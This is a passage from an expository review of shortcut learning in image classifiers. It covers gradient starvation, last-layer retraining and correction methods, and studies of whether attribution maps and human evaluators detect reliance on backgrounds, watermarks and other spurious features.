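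*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It considers a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second, and finds that the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strength. For an idealised, very wide network with weight decay, they proved that if the learning of two features is coupled and $s_1 > s_2$, then

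$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d s_1^2} < 0$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths of the features in the training data, and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker feature. Strengthening the stronger feature makes the network respond less to the weaker one.

They also demonstrated it with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift, the horizontal coordinate alone was just enough to separate the classes, and the network ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and several other standard forms of regularisation didn't restore the curved boundary, but replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs did.

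Gradient starvation isn't always harmful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature is equally dominant in the test images, starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only cause overfitting. The same effect can therefore help a model on test images from the same source as its training images, but make it fail when the test distribution shifts.

### Why the background often comes first

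In the example, I gave location a stronger signal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, tests whether such differences in signal strength matter in practice. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input).

The researchers generated examples from two hidden features and controlled how predictive and how available each was. The core feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut feature was never more predictive than that, but its signal was in some cases many times stronger. The researchers then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier, which may itself use both features when both carry information. Networks relied too much on the more available feature when the two were equally predictive.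 If it was available enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. For example, they were biased towards a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, and the bias grew with the number of layers.

A mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks shows how the two properties trade off. Let $a$ be a feature's availability and $\mu$ a measure of how far it separates the classes, which rises with predictivity. In approximation, the network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

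$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 1.28, and one that is right 70% of the time has a $\mu$ of about 0.52. The model should therefore rely more on the less accurate feature if that feature is more than about 2.4 times as available as the other.

This analysis covers networks with ReLU units, a common kind of nonlinear unit. It finds no such bias in purely linear networks, and the linear models in the experiments were also relatively unbiased. The linear model in the railway example did rely on location, but there both features fitted every photograph, so no errors corrected the greater weight that location gained early in training. In the experiments each feature was sometimes wrong, and training on those errors can rebalance a linear model's weights.

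Size helps make a feature in a picture available to a network. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was a somewhat less reliable guide to the label. They also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. When the background became more predictive in the training set, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour. On the railway, where a person may fill a hundredth of the frame, the background would be considerably more available than the person.

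### Why the two patterns mix

Real correlations usually have exceptions, and exceptions change what the model learns. Suppose location agrees with danger in 95 of 100 photographs. The weight on location grows quickly at first. While the weight on distance is still small, the weight on location stops growing when the model assigns about 95% probability to the answer location suggests. The remaining error is then 0.05 on each of the 95 ordinary photographs and 0.95 on each of the five exceptions, so the errors in each group total 4.75. These errors push the weight on location in opposite directions and cancel, but both groups increase the weight on distance because distance predicts danger correctly in all 100 photographs. With enough training, the weight on distance overtakes the weight on location, and the model classifies the exceptions correctly.

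If this training stopped early, the model would use location instead of distance. Later it uses both, and later still location hardly matters. This is hard to reconcile with Müller and Klausing's view that overfitting, in their sense, comes from training for too long, because here longer training reduces the model's reliance on location, the irrelevant feature.

Unlike the two-feature model, a large network can memorise the five exceptions. Once it has, they no longer contribute any error, and most of the pressure to learn distance is gone. Long training then preserves the shortcut and adds overfitting in the standard sense. Whether a network memorises the exceptions or learns the relevant feature presumably depends on how many exceptions there are and how hard the feature is to extract. Delzer and Bender's networks mostly memorised the exceptions when a label had only eight.

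### Networks that encode the bird and follow the background

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on the background still learns anything about the object. They trained ResNet-50 networks, a larger version of ResNet-18, on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, and tested each one on birds with natural backgrounds and on birds against plain grey. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

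| Training pictures | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without mismatched backgrounds did poorly on mismatched birds. But when the background was removed, it classified birds nearly as well as a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. The two-feature model above behaves the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's scores for a picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, so a weighted sum describes these networks fairly well.

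All of these networks use the bird as well as the background. If they used only the background, they would get almost every mismatched bird wrong, but even the worst of them got more than a third right.

The network in the last row of the table was trained only on birds against grey, so it can't have learned any link between birds and backgrounds. Its accuracy still fell to 75.2% when the images had backgrounds, because unfamiliar clutter was enough to cause errors. Low worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned a shortcut unless a comparison, such as the first row, rules out other causes.

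These networks had an advantage because they had been trained on ImageNet before they saw Waterbirds. In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks that had not seen ImageNet on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as other digits, items of clothing, or photographs of cars and trucks. When the top half always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0% because the networks used the top digit instead of the harder feature. Even so, a simple classifier could read the harder feature from the network's internal values with high accuracy for digits and clothing. It couldn't for cars and trucks unless the training set included some images whose top half didn't match the label. So a network can fail to learn the relevant feature when the shortcut is perfect and the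 relevant feature is much harder to learn.

### Retraining only the last layer

If the network has learned the relevant feature but gives it too little weight, adjusting the weights should be enough. The last layer of a network is a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko and colleagues discarded that layer and trained a new one on a small held-out set with groups of equal size, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They call this deep feature reweighting.

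On standard Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly better than a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training image. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 1% of the pictures. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Mean accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets, largely because the method gave up a clue that usually works in the training data, and the mean weighted the groups in the same proportions as that data.

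The same approach worked to some degree on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues used Xiao and colleagues' pictures with swapped backgrounds. Before retraining, a network classified 92% of the objects correctly on plain black backgrounds and 86% on random ones, so it was using the background as well as the object. Retraining the last layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved both results. When they also included ordinary pictures, accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly fell.

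Reliance on texture was harder to reduce. When a picture's shape and texture matched different classes, the original network chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures without their natural texture raised this to 34.0%, but training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Some of the preference for texture evidently lies in the earlier layers.

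Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group, but the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations. Both findings can hold because worst-group accuracy measures only how often the model is right, and a model can be right while its score still depends partly on the background.

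### Correction when exceptions are scarce

The original experiments with last-layer retraining had a fair number of exceptions, but Delzer and Bender's had very few, which is probably closer to what a hospital would have for a rare disease. They compared five correction methods on their nine training sets, and the table gives average group accuracy for three of the methods on six of the sets. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The counterfactual method alters images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

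| Training set and irrelevant feature | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squares: background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces: watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair: gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Breast cancer: hospital colour | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| The same, with a one-sided correlation | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
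| Follicles: size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

Last-layer retraining did little for the squares because the gradient was close to zero. Delzer and Bender retrained on 32 images from the original training set, which in most cases the network had already memorised, so there was almost no error left to correct. For the follicles they had 372 images, and the network got only 81.6% of them right beforehand, so there was still error to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues had recommended held-out images for this step. Delzer and Bender used training images instead so that every method would work from the same data, and they acknowledge that this probably made last-layer retraining look worse than it is.

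The counterfactual method had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine sets. But its teacher was another network trained on data with equal groups, so it had already learned the task without the shortcut. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, and the experiment doesn't test how well people would do in that role. The method made no difference on the one-sided cancer set, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

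All the methods except the counterfactual one need labels showing which images contain the irrelevant feature. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels by grouping images with similar attribution maps. This worked well for the squares but gave no usable labels for four of the nine sets. Choosing between corrected models was also difficult because the held-out set contained only two images from each small group, so a model's accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With so few images, a model can easily look corrected by luck. All the results come from one small type of network and tasks with two labels, and the researchers treat them as indications of a trend rather than a firm ranking.

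### Reliance in current models

Most of these experiments use convolutional networks that are no longer the state of the art, but the newer models that Bersch and colleagues tested in 2026 still relied partly on an object's surroundings.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one of an image's 196 patches at a time and recorded how much the transformer's confidence in the right label fell. For each image, they then divided the average fall for patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that, on average, a patch of the surroundings influenced the model more than a patch of the object.

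Kang and colleagues found that models with the same architecture relied on the surroundings to substantially different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem by choosing a different training method, even if the images stay the same. But for some ImageNet classes, several models all relied strongly on irrelevant cues, commonly watermarks and background artefacts, in many of the same pictures, so the images are a more likely cause in those classes than the training method.

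The ratio is only a rough measure of reliance. If a watermark covers two patches and the model can recognise it from either one, removing one patch changes little, so the method underestimates the watermark's influence. The method also counts the background inside the object's box as relevant and anything useful outside the box as irrelevant.

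## What explanations show when a model uses an irrelevant feature

An evaluator can detect the railway model's reliance on location A from its explanations only if they differ from those of a model that uses distance. In one famous case, researchers used an attribution map to discover that a classifier was recognising horses by a watermark. But when other researchers later trained models with and without a known flaw, the maps often looked much the same.

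### How a map gets its numbers

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, compares an image $x$ with a baseline image $x'$, often plain black. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the model's output for one label. The integral is the average gradient for that pixel while the image gradually fades in from the baseline. Averaging helps because a model that is already confident may hardly react to a small change in the finished image, so its gradient there is close to zero. The scores of all the pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

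This method would work well if the railway model received distance and location as two separate numbers. For a person near the tracks at A, with a baseline of zero, the weighted sum $s = 2d + l$ gives distance a score of 2 and location a score of 1, while the location-only rule gives them 0 and 1. But a photograph consists of pixels, and the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ gives zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, a purely black object gets no score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical classification of such methods, traces many of their failures to unstated choices, such as the choice of baseline.

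Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back to the pixels in proportion to each unit's contribution. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, a unit with a relevance of 4 that received contributions of 6 and 2 passes back 3 and 1. This keeps the total relevance constant, so the pixel scores add up to the model's output. One variant (LRP-ε) adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable, and another (LRP-αβ) weights positive and negative contributions separately. In the basic rule, a pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by a weight, so a pixel with the value zero again gets no relevance.

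### The horse and the watermark

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects and animals. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses. On some horse pictures, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over small text giving the source of the photograph.

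About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

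The researchers named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "Clever Hans" as another name for a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that the classifier had "overfitted". The classifier probably used different features for different pictures, since most horse pictures had no tag. When the researchers grouped the maps automatically by similarity, they found four patterns: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag on upright pictures, and the tag on wide ones.

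The grouping also revealed that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software had added to make their pictures square. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, even though the maps showed it.

The map suggested what to cut, but the evidence that the classifier used the tag comes mainly from cutting and pasting it. The case doesn't show how often a map highlights a watermark that the model has *not* linked to the label, which people would need to know before treating a highlighted watermark as a warning.

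### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Feature salience*. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points.

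The table gives each group's average AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen dog picture a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50.

| Training pictures | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

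The confounded networks' score dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer indicated the animal, which shows that they had learned to use it. They still did fairly well without any watermarks, so they were also using the animal itself.

Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and produced maps with five attribution methods. They measured how much importance each map gave to the watermarked area:

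$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance per pixel in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance per pixel in the whole image}}$$

A value of 2 means the area received twice as much importance per pixel as the whole image. The value was around 2 for watermarked pictures and around 1 for the same pictures without the watermark, whichever collection the network had trained on. It was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the value should have been high for the confounded networks and clearly lower for the others.

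The next table shows the percentage of the variation in this measure that each factor explains ($R^2$). Deconvolution and Gradient SHAP are two other gradient-based methods.

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
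| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The middle column matters most to an evaluator because it compares networks for which the watermark indicated the animal with networks for which it didn't. The larger figures on the right come mostly from the networks trained without watermarks, which differed in the wrong direction. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use a model, also gave more importance to the area when it contained the watermark (39%).

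The 2% and 3% figures slightly understate the effect of training. Clark and colleagues calculated them on pictures with and without watermarks together, where the presence of the watermark alone accounts for 61% to 70% of the variation. Training explains roughly 5% to 10% of the rest, which is still far too little for someone looking at a single map to notice.

A second experiment weakens the objection that the confounded networks relied too little on the watermark for it to show. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. These networks fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, so they relied heavily on brightness. With four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness was still higher for brighter test pictures and lower for darker ones, regardless of how the networks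 were trained. The fifth method, deconvolution, produced maps that changed with lightness only for the confounded networks, as one would want.

### Suppressors, signs and default settings

A map can also highlight a watermark because the model is correcting for it. Suppose that the brightness $b$ of a patch of fur helps to tell dogs from cats, and that a watermark over the patch adds $w$ to it. The model receives $x_1 = b + w$ from the fur, and can measure the watermark separately as $x_2 = w$. If watermarks are equally common on cats and dogs, $x_2$ contains no information about the animal. The model should use it anyway, because

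$$x_1 - x_2 = b$$

A feature like $x_2$ is a suppressor. It doesn't predict the label, but it helps the model remove noise from a feature that does. With $b = 0.5$ and $w = 0.3$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 0.8 and $x_2$ a score of −0.3. Without the watermark, the scores are 0.5 and 0, although the output is 0.5 in both cases.

An evaluator who saw this watermark highlighted might reject a good model. Clark and colleagues' balanced networks may have used the watermark in this way, and they scored about 0.89 on all three tests. Such a model does use an irrelevant feature in addition to relevant ones, but this makes its output less sensitive to the watermark. Pasting the watermark onto a picture, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag, would distinguish this model from one that relies on the watermark to classify pictures, because the output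 of a model that suppresses the watermark perfectly wouldn't change.

The example also shows a weakness in Clark and colleagues' measure. They took the absolute value of every score because they were interested in importance in general, not for one class. Here the absolute scores add up to 1.1 with the watermark and 0.5 without it, which looks like a large effect, but the signed scores add up to 0.5 both times. Signed maps might therefore separate confounded from balanced networks better than unsigned ones, though the evaluator would have to add up positive and negative patches by eye.

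The maps may also have been partly accurate in giving importance to watermarks. The scores of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermarks did affect their outputs. A map that highlights a watermark can therefore correctly show its influence on the output for that picture, even though the network never learned to connect watermarks with dogs or cats. However, an evaluator usually wants to know whether the network learned such a connection.

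The methods are harder to defend against Clark and colleagues' test with inverted colour coding. They trained new networks on images where 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, the reverse of the usual coding, and these networks performed about as well as the earlier ones. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without the watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel's value, or by its distance from the baseline, and the bright watermark now had values near zero. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

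Clark and colleagues used default settings for all of these results, partly to stay close to the horse study. Other settings might do better, but tuning them normally requires knowing which parts of the image the model should use. A developer looking for an unknown flaw has no labelled example of it to tune on. Changing the baseline wouldn't solve the problem either, because a grey baseline, for example, assigns zero attribution to grey pixels.

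Other studies suggest that maps do depend on the model to some extent. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) linked barely visible artefacts, such as the faint colour pattern of a faulty camera sensor, to the labels of training images. On one dataset, training with the sensor pattern reduced accuracy on clean images from 87.2% to 40.4%. They then measured how far each network's maps differed from those of a network trained on clean images. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, the average difference was 15.9 for the network trained with the sensor pattern and 7.5 between two networks trained on clean images.

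Training evidently changed these maps. But the comparison needs a clean version of the same network, which someone reviewing a finished model rarely has, and a large difference doesn't identify the artefact. Müller and colleagues seem undecided. They write in their abstract that such shortcuts are difficult to detect with explanations, but are more hopeful in their results section.

Clark and colleagues also didn't test Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse map from one of the last layers of a network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that the Grad-CAM maps of a hand-sign classifier became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the weights in its final stages. The maps therefore depended on the weights, unlike the output of an edge filter, which would have stayed the same. The test doesn't show whether Grad-CAM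 would distinguish two trained networks that rely on different features. In the same study, a related method produced neater maps, tightly confined to the fingers, but they represented the model less well. When the researchers kept only the region that these maps highlighted, the model's confidence fell by 97.4% on average.

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared maps from networks that predicted how authentic people would judge AI-generated images to be. Retrained copies of one architecture mostly produced consistent maps, but maps from different architectures agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. If conspicuous parts of the image fully determined a map, different networks should produce similar maps, so these results fit an account in which both the image and the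 network shape the map. An evaluator can't tell from the results whether two networks use different cues or whether the method displays the same cue differently.

In the horse study, the maps of two models differed on the same picture, which is better evidence than a single map that highlights the watermark. But the models were of different types, and LRP works differently on each, so the difference alone wouldn't have shown that one model relied on the watermark.

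### Artefacts missing from the inspected image

An attribution map distributes importance over one image, so it can't highlight anything that isn't in that image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this with a network that tells sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not to the test pictures. The network learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM map highlighted mainly the sheep. To an evaluator, the network would have seemed to use the correct part of the image but misclassify the animal, perhaps because the sheep was unusual.

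The same thing would happen when the near-and-at-A rule misses a person on the tracks at a place other than A. The rule fails because A is absent, so a map of that photograph has no pixels of A to highlight. The map could show a bright patch over the person.

Clark and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, though it is less obvious. In the confounded collection, a missing watermark indicated a cat as reliably as a watermark indicated a dog. Yet for pictures without the watermark, the explanations assigned only average importance to the area where it would have appeared.

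Bacha and George therefore look for the cause in the training images. Their method has two steps:

1. It scores each training image by how similar its effect on the parameters is to that of the test image. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients, $\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(z)\right)$. It is close to 1 if a training step that reduces the loss on one image would also reduce it on the other, and negative if the step would increase it.
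2. For the training images with the most extreme scores, it calculates how much the score would change if each pixel of the *training* image changed slightly, and displays the result as a heatmap.

For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with the red square, and the heatmap was brightest over the square. In another test, Bacha and George added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a small training set. As the network relied on the patch more, the patch took up a larger share of the brightest pixels. Part of this rise may have occurred because more of the selected training images contained a patch. The patches were also conspicuous, so the experiments don't rule out the bias towards salient areas that Clark and colleagues found in ordinary maps.

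### Background importance in sound models

As a simpler check, some developers calculate what share of the importance falls on the object and treat a large share on the background as a sign of a fault. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 German traffic signs. The surroundings were random in the uncorrelated collections, while in the correlated ones each sign appeared in its normal setting, such as the countryside for a wild animal warning or a town for a warning about children.

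The share of importance on the background rose only slightly with correlation. For a modern network that Sielemann and colleagues trained on frontal views, 65.9% of the positive importance fell on the sign when the background was random, and 63.3% when it was correlated. So even with random backgrounds, which were useless in training, about a third of the importance fell on the background.

Other factors changed the share on the sign more than the correlation did. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share rose by about 3 to 8 percentage points. They suggest that a network has to use the border between sign and background to recognise a shape, which is unnecessary if all the signs are triangles. These networks also had only 25 signs to tell apart, which may have contributed. The choice of network and attribution method mattered too. With Grad-CAM,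 the share was 55% for the modern network and 92% for an older one, although both had trained on the same uncorrelated pictures. In one comparison, Grad-CAM showed more background importance in the network trained on random surroundings than in the one trained on correlated surroundings.

The correlation also hardly reduced accuracy. The modern network trained on correlated frontal views scored 99.89% on new pictures with correlated backgrounds and 99.80% on new pictures with random backgrounds. The background would matter more in a harder task, but we can't tell how much from the importance share alone.

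An earlier paper, *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020), compared 32 networks and found that more powerful ones could predict more from the background alone. They were also better at recognising objects after the researchers removed or replaced the background. A network can therefore learn more about backgrounds even while depending on them less.

In the railway example, an explanation has to show some importance outside the person, because a model can't estimate how far someone is from the tracks without using the tracks. A check that counted only the person's pixels as relevant would penalise the distance-only rule for doing what its developers wanted.

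### How concept images are selected

Concept images avoid some of these problems because the evaluator compares whole pictures or parts of pictures instead of interpreting a heatmap. But the collection they come from and the method of choosing them both affect what the pictures have in common.

Concept relevance propagation extends LRP. It passes relevance back from the output through one chosen unit and blocks the other units in the same layer, which gives a separate heatmap for that unit. Achtibat and colleagues use it to rank images by how much the unit contributed to the output. Ranking by activation can give different images, because a unit can respond strongly to an image without affecting the decision. The evaluator sees the highest-ranked images, often cropped or masked to the area relevant to the unit.

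CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't assume that a concept corresponds to a single unit. It cuts pictures of one class into smaller pieces and records the network's activations for each piece in a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations that serves as a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept each piece contains. For each concept, the evaluator sees the pieces that contain the most of it. A separate step estimates each concept's importance by varying its amount and observing how the output changes. The size of the pieces matters because if a bridge and a person appear together in most of them, the method can combine the two into one concept.

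Suppose now that the railway evaluator sees five whole photographs and sorts their features into retained and varied ones. The model uses only location, so the selection method picks photographs of A and pays no attention to people. In the railway collection, 95% of the scenes at A also show a person near the tracks. If the five photographs are a random sample of the scenes at A, the probability that all of them show a person near the tracks is

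$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

In about three out of four such sets, then, both the location and the person's position are retained, so the photographs look exactly like those of a model that uses both features. An evaluator who initially considered the two models equally probable should, after seeing one of these sets, put the probability that the model uses both at only 56%.

The same calculation applies to a sound model that uses only distance. Its photographs show people near the tracks, and 95% of those scenes are at A. All five photographs will show A 77% of the time, and the evaluator may wrongly suspect that the model uses location. The table gives the probability that all five photographs show a person near the tracks at A. In the right-hand column, the photographs come from a collection in which location is independent of danger.

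| What the model uses | Same collection as in training | Location independent of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 77% | 3% |
| Distance only | 77% | 3% |
| Both, for scenes near the tracks at A | 100% | 100% |

Showing more photographs from the training collection helps only slowly. A random sample needs 14 photographs for a better-than-even chance of including at least one exception, and 59 for a 95% chance. Real methods show the highest-ranked photographs instead of a random sample. If a person near the tracks partly hides the crossing, a unit that detects the crossing will rank photographs without that person higher, and exceptions will be more common than in a random sample. If the unit also responds slightly to people, exceptions will be rarer, and the highest-ranked photographs may include none.

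## Whether people find a planted shortcut with the help of explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help people find a fault by planting a shortcut. They add an artefact to the training images of one class, or choose the images so that one background always goes with one label, and then check that the model relies on it. Because they know which model is flawed, they can count how many people detect the flaw. In several experiments most participants detected it, but the artefact was large or the researchers had named it beforehand. When Adebayo and colleagues gave no warning, people who saw explanations doubted the flawed model more than people who saw none, but they didn't reject it.

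### Wolves on snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

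The explanations came from LIME, a method the same paper introduced. LIME hides different parts of a picture, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. It displays the parts that contributed most to the classifier's answer. For a husky that the classifier had labelled a wolf, LIME displayed patches of snow.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but without explanations. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky on snow. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent readers judged whether each student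 had mentioned snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look and the repeated question may account for part of the change. All ten of the classifier's answers, including its two mistakes, fitted the snow rule, so a student could work it out from the photographs alone. Twelve of the 27 students had already mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, although they had other guesses as well. Seventeen distrusted the classifier from the start, possibly just because it had got two of the ten photographs wrong. Still, 13 more students mentioned snow after seeing the explanations, which seems too many to attribute to a second look alone.

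Someone reviewing the railway system might not see such helpful mistakes. Location A fits the label in 95% of the training photographs, so the location-only model has about a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of getting ten random ones all right. If it does, she has to find the fault from the explanations alone.

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment on text, with people who weren't machine-learning experts. Two classifiers labelled documents as being about Christianity or atheism. One scored higher on test documents from the same source as the training data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on clues such as authors' names. Participants who compared explanations of both classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that worked better elsewhere, but an evaluator with only one finished model can't make this comparison.

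### Predicting what the model will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used a similar set of wolf and husky pictures, but added control groups and measured understanding more objectively. Participants had to predict the model's answers to new pictures instead of saying whether they trusted it.

The 242 participants were recruited online and divided into eight groups. In each of three rounds, they studied five pictures with the model's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Six groups also saw an attribution map with each study picture, and each group's maps came from a different method. A seventh group saw no maps. The eighth saw heatmaps of whatever was visually conspicuous in the picture, computed without the model, to control for the possibility that any heatmap would make people pay more attention. Nobody saw maps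 while making predictions.

The model was wrong on half of the pictures, so participants who simply named the animal would have predicted its answer 50% of the time. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The occlusion method covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes.

| Maps | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
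| Unrelated to the model | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Gradient times pixel value | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |

People did significantly better with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad maps than with no map. Since the unrelated heatmaps didn't help, the benefit probably came from what the maps showed about the model. This is stronger evidence than the original experiment gave.

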